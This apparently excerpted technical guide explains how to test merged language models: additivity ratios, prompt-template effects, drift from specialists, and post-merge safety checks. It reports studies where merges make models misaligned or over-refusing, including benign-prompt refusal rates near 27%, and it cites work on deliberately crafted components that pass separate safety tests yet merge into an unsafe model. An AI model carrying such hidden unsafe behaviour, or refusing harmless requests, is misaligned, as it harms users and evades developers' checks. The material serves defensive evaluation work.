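Two vectors for the same task were the least additive, though Zhu and colleagues had expected them to be among the most. Two code vectors have no competing aims, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that two objectives conflict. Adding both vectors applies much the same change twice, and the network's response may level off.

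The result also depends on the prompt. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the ratio is for code and safety than for code and mathematics. All the models used adapters except the one marked "full", in which training changed every weight.

| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 0.5B, full | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5 | not tested | 0.1 | 2.0 | not tested |
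| Code | 6.2 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 5.3 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Safety | 5.5 | not tested | 2.0 | 3.9 | not tested |

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the excess is about six points on code prompts and essentially zero on mathematics prompts. On mathematics prompts, the divergence from the additive prediction was 2.4 times as large for code and safety as for code and mathematics, but the ratios were about the same because the total change was also 2.3 times as large. On code prompts, the divergence was 4.7 times as large and the total change only 1.4 times. Because merges that interact unequally can have the same ratio, a developer should report the divergence and the total change as well as the ratio.

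### Predicting unseen pairs

Zhu and colleagues also made predictions about two further tasks, summarization and translation, before training adapters for them. They expected high ratios when either was paired with safety or instructions, and low ratios when either was paired with mathematics. Comparing each of the four pairs expected to be high with each of the two expected to be low gave eight comparisons. All eight came out as predicted when averaged over six kinds of prompt.

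The margin was sometimes narrow. Safety with summarization, a "high" pair, averaged 9.4%, while mathematics with summarization, a "low" pair, averaged 8.5%. The six pairs also share adapters, so the comparisons aren't independent. There were only twelve ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect result has a one-in-twelve chance of occurring at random. All eight comparisons were correct on instruction, safety and summarization prompts, but only four were correct on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts.

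Weight geometry would have predicted these results poorly. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues found no significant grouping of the task vectors by task, even though the excess on code prompts was 6.2 points. A companion paper, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), reports that cosine similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with measured interaction on new pairs. The size of the non-additive part of the model's activations had a correlation of about 0.65, which is high enough to screen pairs roughly.

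### The prompt template

The main warning from this work is about prompt format. Language models usually receive a request inside a *template*, fixed text that marks the instruction and the place for the response. Zhu and colleagues took 60 public code prompts and measured the excess of code and safety over code and mathematics in three formats.

| Format of the same 60 prompts | Excess, in percentage points |
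|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 |
| Alpaca template, used to train the adapters | 0.3 |
| ChatML template, not used to train the adapters | 12.5 |

A developer who tested the merge only in the training template would have concluded that the two pairs were equally additive. Zhu and colleagues predicted that the ChatML template would also shrink the excess, but the excess remained large.

According to the companion paper, the ratio is small because its denominator, the total change in output, grew. The Alpaca template matches both adapters' training data, so both adapters strongly change the next token. With the template, the total change rose about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the divergence from the additive prediction did not shrink. Two other instruction templates had the same effect, but a prefix of similar length without an instruction did not.

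If a product always uses the training template, the small ratio correctly indicates that the interaction is a small part of the total change, though the interaction may still be present. The ratio can also change greatly as more vectors are merged. In the same template, it rose from 0.003 with two vectors to 0.82 with six. Zhu notes that the template's apparent protection is specific to two-vector merges.

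Testing whether generated programs work did not reveal the contrast either. For each pair, Zhu and colleagues calculated the non-additive part of the pass rate, which is the merged model's score plus the starting model's, minus the two specialists' scores. On HumanEval+, this part was 4.1 points larger in magnitude for code and safety than for code and mathematics, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.6. On MBPP+, it was 0.15 points smaller. The HumanEval+ interval is wide enough to include a substantial effect, so these tests couldn't show that the merge was free of interaction.

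### When additivity and damage come apart

The main test covers only the first token of the response. Zhu and colleagues also tested later tokens by feeding the models reference answers and measuring their predictions along the way. The excess on these tokens was 3.7 points on code and 1.9 on mathematics, so the near-zero result on mathematics prompts applies only to the first token. Neither test measures what happens when a model continues from its own earlier words.

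Three seeds can show whether a result is consistent, but they provide little statistical evidence. If there were no real effect, all three differences would still have the predicted sign one time in eight.

The additive prediction also applies only to additive merges. TIES deletes and averages entries, which left the combined change at 40% to 70% of its length under plain addition. The prediction therefore overshoots, and the divergence was 1.4 to 7 times as large. Testing a TIES merge this way would require a different prediction of what TIES should produce without interactions.

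More fundamentally, the interaction ratio does not detect damage that is perfectly additive. In the one-layer example, the ratio would be zero even though the merged layer was worse at both tasks.

Zhu found a similar pattern in a real model. The code specialist scored about 0.91 on coding prompts, but merging six task vectors at 1.5 times their normal strength reduced the score to 0.42. Zhu then removed the non-additive part of the merged model's activations, computed by subtracting the vectors' separate effects. The code score did not recover, even when Zhu removed this part at every token position, so the sum of the separate effects had caused the drop.

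In the same setting, the interaction ratio was a poor guide to which merging rule worked best.

| Merging rule | Code score | Interaction ratio | Distance from specialists' activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming small entries only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Plain sum | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

TIES had the highest ratio and the best score. Its ratio was highest partly because Zhu calculated a separate additive prediction for each rule. With one shared prediction, the ratios differed by at most 0.015, so they barely distinguished the rules. Ranking the four rules by the distance between the merged model's activations and those of the specialists gave the correct order.

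The activation distance also ranked the rules correctly on a 7-billion-parameter model, in the only one of three runs that met Zhu's criterion for collapse. However, this evidence covers only four rules, and all these merges were unusually strong. TIES and trimming make the combined update smaller, so the distance may mainly detect excessive strength, in which case lowering λ would be the first remedy to try.

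### Drift from the specialists

Distance from the specialists can be measured in outputs as well as activations. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not To Interfere*, define cross-task interference as the average distance between each specialist's output probabilities and the merged model's, on the specialist's own kind of input:

drift = average over specialists i of [average distance(specialist i, merged model) on task i's inputs]

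One suitable distance is *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the safety specialist refuses a request 90% of the time and the merged model refuses it 70% of the time, the distance is 0.2. The test needs prompts but no correct answers. It also works for TIES merges and distilled models, because it doesn't require an additive prediction.

A related test can begin before the merge. Ramesh and colleagues ran each of eight specialist image models on the other seven tasks and measured how far its predictions had moved from the pretrained model's. Many predictions had moved considerably, although the models had never been trained on those tasks.

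Ramesh and colleagues found that these side effects matter. They kept the specialist for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, at full strength and gradually added the other seven task vectors, which reduced its accuracy from 97.6% to 41.0%. They then retrained the other seven specialists to keep their predictions on their own tasks while matching the pretrained model on the other tasks. Adding the task vectors from these retrained specialists lowered SVHN accuracy only to 94.9%. The SVHN specialist was the same in both tests, so the improvement must come from changes to the other vectors.

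Like the earlier penalties on side effects, this retraining suits separate skills better than broad values such as honesty, where it would also remove intended changes. A large side effect is therefore a reason to inspect the responses, but not necessarily a fault.

Drift doesn't distinguish improvement from damage either. Ramesh and colleagues merged five Llama specialists by scaled addition. The merged model scored 90.9 on the safety benchmark XSTest, above the safety specialist's 84.6, but only 48.8 on instruction following, below the same specialist's 60.8. Measured by drift, both changes would count as interference.

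One way to focus on losses is to measure *consistency*, the share of the specialist's correct answers that the merged model also gets right. If both models answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, their accuracy is the same, but they might share only 20 correct answers, a consistency of 33%. Ramesh and colleagues found a consistency of 25.7% on instruction following for one merging method that tunes its coefficients to make predictions more confident. Adapting the specialists before merging raised it to 78.7%.

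A developer can also estimate drift without building the merge. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) multiplies the Jacobian, the matrix used in linearized training, by the second task vector to predict how that vector will shift the logits and which answers will change. The location of the measurement matters:

predicted change = J(x; θ₀ + τ₁) · τ₂

The developer needs to measure the Jacobian at the specialist that will receive the new vector, θ₀ + τ₁, not at the shared starting model. On three CLIP models, a forecast made at the starting model was nearly orthogonal to the actual change in the logits. Forecasts made there were less misleading in small trials with language-model adapters. When the new vector was added at full strength, a single measurement became less accurate, but two measurements along the path from the specialist to the merged model recovered nearly all the drift. A team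 that has only the shared starting model may therefore be unable to forecast how its component will affect another team's specialist.

### Controls and silent errors

A merge can also score well on a test because of a skill that isn't specific to the component being tested. Pulici and colleagues first tested their adapters with the relevant article included in the prompt. A random adapter, trained on some other article, recovered 82% of the advantage that the adapter trained on the relevant article had over the base model. When the article was left out and the adapter had to supply the fact itself, the random adapter recovered only 2%. Most of the advantage in the first test had come from the ability to extract answers from a given text, which every adapter had learned.

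Testing merged adapters only with the article available did not reveal how much merging had lost. With 16 or more articles, merged adapters recovered 87% to 89% of the specialists' advantage when they could read the article, but only 12% to 16% when they couldn't. Joint training recovered 94% without the article. Dilution may explain the loss better than conflict does, because averaging 16 adapters leaves each at a sixteenth of its strength.

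A safety component needs a similar control, an unrelated adapter trained in the same format. If this adapter raises the refusal rate almost as much as the safety component does, the test is measuring the effect of the format rather than the safety training.

Software mistakes can also look like interference. Pulici and colleagues at first divided both LoRA factors by the number of adapters, N, before multiplying them, which scaled each adapter's own update by 1/N² instead of 1/N. Performance fell smoothly from 82% of the specialists' score with four adapters to 62% with 32, and they mistakenly attributed the drop to merging itself. In another case, a default length limit cut off the answer in every training example for 44% of the articles.

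Calculations of how much non-additivity each layer creates should use 32-bit precision because they subtract nearly equal numbers. When Zhu did this calculation at 16-bit precision, 75% to 90% of the result was rounding error.

A component that passes the tests in one combination may fail them in another. *Will it Merge?* (2026) scores an update by how well its knowledge survives merging with other updates, and reports that some updates are much more stable than others. A developer who expects to add components later should therefore repeat the tests with several combinations.

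### An order for the tests

The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. For a merge of n components, the additive prediction is the sum of the logits from the n single-component models minus n − 1 times the starting model's logits. Testing five components this way requires seven models: the starting model, the five single-component models and the full merge. If the merge's output diverges widely from the prediction, testing the ten possible pairs can help locate the source. If reward models are available, the covariance between their scores can be an additional but unreliable warning sign.

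| Test | What a good result can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run each component alone through the merging and evaluation software, and reproduce its known score | Many errors in scale, template or precision | Conflicts between components, or scaling errors that appear only with several |
| 2. Compare norms, cosines and sign conflicts | Near-duplicate updates and one component far larger than the rest | Different updates that affect the same prompts |
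| 3. Run each component alone on the other components' prompts | Large side effects on those prompts | Effects that appear only when components are combined |
| 4. Compare an additive merge with its additive prediction, with and without the template, alongside a control pair | Large interactions in the first token on the tested prompts | Damage that adds up exactly, and problems later in the response |
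| 5. Measure drift and consistency against each specialist on its own prompts | Widespread loss of the specialist's behaviour there | Failures on prompts that need several components |
| 6. Test the finished model's behaviour, including refusals, and repeat with one component left out at a time | Large losses in the behaviours tested, and a single component as their cause | Rare failures and behaviours that nobody tested |
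| 7. Compare any remaining loss with a model trained jointly on the same objectives | A large avoidable loss relative to that model | A better combination that neither method found |

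## Checking safety behaviour after a merge

A developer might merge a medical model with a safe general assistant to add medical knowledge while keeping the assistant's refusals of dangerous requests. But the merge can weaken those refusals or carry over a fault from the medical model.

Hammoud and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model unsafe. To prevent this, they optimize each merge on synthetic safety data. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the damage also depends on the starting model. They added either a mathematics adapter or a public "uncensored" model to three instruction-tuned models, using four merge rules and five strengths. They then sent each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if two classifiers agreed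 that it was.

| Starting model | Harmful responses before merging | With mathematics | With the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

Results from the four merge rules differed by at most 3.5 points, so the choice of components mattered far more than the choice of rule. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement from the mathematics adapter to a scoring error on requests for copyrighted text. On Mistral, which had the weakest refusals to begin with, even this adapter increased harmful responses. A skill component that is harmless on one model may therefore weaken refusals on another.

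Ma and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the weights. They compared each starting model with a version edited to stop it refusing, and took the main directions of the difference between their weights. They measured how much of each task vector's squared length lay in those directions. The share was 99% for the uncensored model and 0.1% for the mathematics model. The first figure was so high partly because the directions came from the same kind of edit.

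However, another uncensored model, made by further training, also had a share of only 0.1%. Merging it into Qwen raised harmful responses from 20% to 47%. An ordinary instruction-following adapter, with a share of 3.4%, raised them to 28%. As with other comparisons of weights, low overlap is not evidence that a component is safe to add.

Testing with fixed requests can also understate the risk. Some merged models refused most of these requests but complied much more often with adversarial versions, though the starting model was sometimes just as vulnerable to them.

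### Adding an alignment vector to an expert

Merging can also make an unsafe model safer. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) introduced MergeAlign, which adds two task vectors to a pretrained model at full strength. The domain vector comes from a medical or financial expert model, and the alignment vector comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general assistant that Meta trained from the same pretrained model. The table gives average scores on five tests per domain and the share of safe responses to two sets of harmful prompts. For comparison, it includes expert models that received preference training through an adapter.

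| Model | Domain score | Safe, HH red-team prompts | Safe, BeaverTails prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 58.1 (medicine), 70.8 (finance) | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Medical expert | 61.4 | 29.7% | 67.8% |
| Medical expert, preference training | 59.8 | 45.8% | 81.5% |
| Medical expert, MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Financial expert | 74.5 | 53.0% | 79.7% |
| Financial expert, preference training | 74.1 | 49.6% | 83.7% |
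| Financial expert, MergeAlign | 74.1 | 97.9% | 99.7% |

MergeAlign brought both experts close to the assistant's safety scores with almost no loss in the domain averages. The comparison with preference training is less informative, because that training used only 7,000 examples, while the alignment vector comes from Meta's much larger training effort. Training all the medical expert's weights on preferences did better than training only an adapter, reaching 89.6% on BeaverTails.

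Some losses also don't show in the averages. The financial expert's score on questions about company reports fell from 74.4 to 67.6, while its score on classifying the sentiment of financial news rose from 65.6 to 74.3.

Both safety tests consist of harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The domain scores show that the merged models still answer medical and financial questions, but not how they treat harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking about the fatal dose of a drug to prevent an overdose. Testing such requests would show whether the experts became safer or just more likely to refuse.

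With Qwen2.5 models, the method made a coding expert safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a mathematics expert both less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning may be especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

A developer can use a similar method to repair a model that became less safe during fine-tuning. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues merge the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it started from, and find that this reduces the loss of safety.

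Moving an aligned model towards an unaligned one can make it less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions, and reports that safety scores on a test of toxic text fall as the pretrained model's share grows, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly change. The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model alone. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since a merged model's behaviour need not fall between that of the two original models.

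### A high refusal rate with other losses

Two safety components can also interfere with each other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small instruction-tuned model. They trained one on the CARES dataset to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other on the WildJailbreak dataset to refuse harmful requests in adversarial wording. They then merged the copies with equal weights.

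| Model | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
| Averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% |

SLERP interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, but the specialists' weights were so close together that it gave almost the same result as averaging.

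All four merges kept most of the refusals and lost most of the grading ability. DARE with TIES refused the most adversarial prompts, but it also refused 27% of benign prompts, nearly four times the original model's rate, and almost never graded a prompt correctly. Averaging refused slightly fewer adversarial prompts and considerably fewer benign ones, but a developer who looked only at adversarial refusals would have chosen DARE with TIES.

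The grading scores don't quite establish Choudhary and colleagues' claim that refusal overwrote the recognition of harm. Random guessing among four levels would be right 25% of the time, so a score of 0.6% suggests the merged model usually gave no grade. The original Gemma scored only 0.3%, which suggests the test depends heavily on a response format the grading specialist had learned. The merged models could still tell many harmful prompts from harmless ones, since the one made by averaging refused 81% of the adversarial prompts and 19% of the benign ones. Comparing the probabilities a merged model assigns to the four grades would help show whether it had lost the ability to grade harm or had only stopped writing the grade.

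Choudhary and colleagues point to the difference in the two task vectors' sizes to explain the loss. In every layer, the refusal vector's norm was four to five times that of the grading vector. The refusal specialist had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on about 9,000, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. Opposing directions can't easily explain the loss, because the vectors were almost orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011.

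This explanation fits TIES well, since sign election favours the larger vector, and the refusal vector determined the sign in 73.5% of the disagreements. It fits averaging less directly, because averaging halves both vectors whatever their sizes. The refusal update may be large enough to produce refusals even at half strength, while the smaller grading update may become too weak to produce grades. If so, the grading ability would have disappeared even without the refusal component. Testing the grading update alone at half strength would distinguish this dilution from interference.

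To reduce the difference in size, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The averaged model still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly, and its refusal rate on adversarial prompts fell to 58.8%. Merging with DARE and TIES raised the grading score to 20.0%, but the merged model refused only 29.2% of adversarial prompts, almost exactly the original model's rate before refusal training.

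The size of the refusal update therefore affected which behaviour survived under DARE with TIES, but reducing it didn't produce a merge that performed both tasks. The new refusal specialist was weaker on its own, at 77.0%, which makes the two experiments harder to compare. Scaling the original vectors to the same norm before merging would be a cleaner test. The study covers only one small model and one pair of components. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with larger models, some merges reduced needless refusals.

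### Combining narrow harmful fine-tunes

Some faults persist after merging because several components share them. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice. For comparison, they merged the same kind of misaligned adapter with a benign one, scaled to the same norm.

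The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after merging. When both adapters were misaligned, 100% is the weighted average of their separate rates. When one was benign, 100% is the misaligned adapter's own rate.

| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
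| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

The two harmful datasets covered different subjects but produced much the same general fault. In a separate study of Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf found that three models with narrow harmful training shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. The similarity between the shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. When changes point in the same direction, averaging them preserves most of their effect.

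As the benign adapter's share of a merge increased, broad misalignment fell faster than the narrow harm that the harmful adapter had learned directly. When the benign adapter made up 40% of a merge on Qwen, the model retained 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four harmful adapters and seven mixing proportions, the model retained significantly more of the narrow harm than of the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 cases, and significantly less in none. A developer who tested such a merge only with general questions might conclude that it was safe while it still gave dangerous medical advice.

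This pattern depends on the other adapter in the merge. When Zhou and Rodolà left the adapters at their original sizes, one benign adapter, trained for a retrieval task, removed both kinds of misalignment even at 10% of the merge. They also found that TIES removed more of both than averaging did, so a merging rule may remove harmful behaviour well because it weakens everything.

Nadaf compared merging with joint training on bad data from four domains: medicine, finance, extreme sports and insecure code. Joint training used all four domains together, while the merge added four adapters, each trained on one domain. Both used the same total amount of data. Nadaf wrote a misaligned and an aligned answer to each of a set of questions unrelated to the training data, and measured how much the log-probability of each answer rose.

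| Combination | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.3 |
| Merged adapters | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |

Joint training raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 12.6 more than merging did, which Nadaf takes as evidence that the domains reinforce one another during training. But it also raised the log-probability of the aligned answers by more than merging did. The difference between the two log-probabilities moved about 9 further towards misalignment in the merged model than in the jointly trained one. This difference is closer to what a developer wants to know, because it compares two possible answers to the same question. However, it isn't a clean measure either, because the aligned answers became more likely under every kind of fine-tuning, for reasons Nadaf did not identify.

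The jointly trained model gave answers judged misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one domain, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). A model trained on only code and finance reached 41.0%. A model trained jointly on benign data from four domains gave misaligned answers only 1.0% of the time, so the variety of the data alone did not cause the misalignment. Joint training and merging clearly affect the model differently, but these results don't show which is safer.

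Joint training had a clearer advantage when Zhou and Rodolà tested a useful ability, discovering a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. They used *activation oracles*, which are adapters that read another model's activations and answer questions about them, and which could help an auditor find hidden behaviour. One oracle was trained on classification, another on questions about system prompts, and a third on both. None was trained to discover secret words. On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the best merge and at most 9.5% for either of the other two oracles.

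Better coefficients would not have closed this gap. Zhou and Rodolà found that the weighted sum of the two separate updates closest to the joint update accounted for only 37% of the joint update's squared length. Joint training changed the weights in directions that neither separate run used. A developer who needs an auditing tool with this ability would have to train it jointly, even if both separate oracles performed well on their own tasks.

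### Broken text that looks safe

Merged models can produce degenerate text in places even when their overall performance appears to improve. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* (Qing, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) found this in some merges intended to align language models with different human preferences. The study used sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three merge methods: task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES.

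This matters for safety tests because a garbled answer to a harmful request rarely contains usable instructions. A classifier may then mark it as safe, which lowers the rate of harmful responses even though the model has not learned to refuse. Ma and colleagues also warn that a merge that has lost its abilities can refuse everything and so appear safe. They therefore report a mathematics score alongside each safety score.

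A mathematics score can miss incoherent text, since a model can give the right number after several broken sentences. The developer also has to read a sample of complete responses, including long ones, and count incoherent answers separately from refusals. If a merged model gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, refuses 60% and produces broken text for the other 35%, reporting only that 95% of its responses were safe would hide a serious fault.

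### Testing the merged model itself

Safety tests on the components can't show that the merged model is safe, because merging changes how strongly each component acts and which other changes act alongside it. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates that someone can also deliberately build components that pass safety tests separately but produce an unsafe model once merged.

The developer should therefore run the starting model, each component and the finished merge on the same prompts, in the format that the product will use, since the prompt template can change the result. The prompts should include harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. For example, a request for help with poisoning someone could be paired with a question about which household products are poisonous to a child. A model that refuses both or answers both has failed to distinguish them.

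General safety questions are not enough if a component came from a narrow domain. The bad medical advice in Zhou and Rodolà's merges lasted longer than the broad misalignment, so a merge with a medical component needs to be tested with medical safety questions, and one with a coding component needs to be tested with requests for harmful code. This also applies to components the developer believes are benign, because the developer may not know what was in the training data.

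The number of prompts also limits what a test can show. If a merged model gives no harmful answers to 300 varied requests, the true rate for similar requests could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Smaller changes take more prompts to detect. The rise from 20% to 28% that the instruction-following adapter caused would be detectable with 400 prompts, but with 50 it could easily be chance.

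Comparing harmful compliance with needless refusal helps a developer decide how to fix a bad result. If the merge complies with fewer harmful requests than the starting model but refuses more harmless ones, it may only have traded helpfulness for caution. Lowering the safety component's coefficient could then restore the balance. If both kinds of error have increased, the merge has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Making it more or less cautious will reduce one error but increase the other, so the developer should look for the component responsible or train on both kinds of request together.
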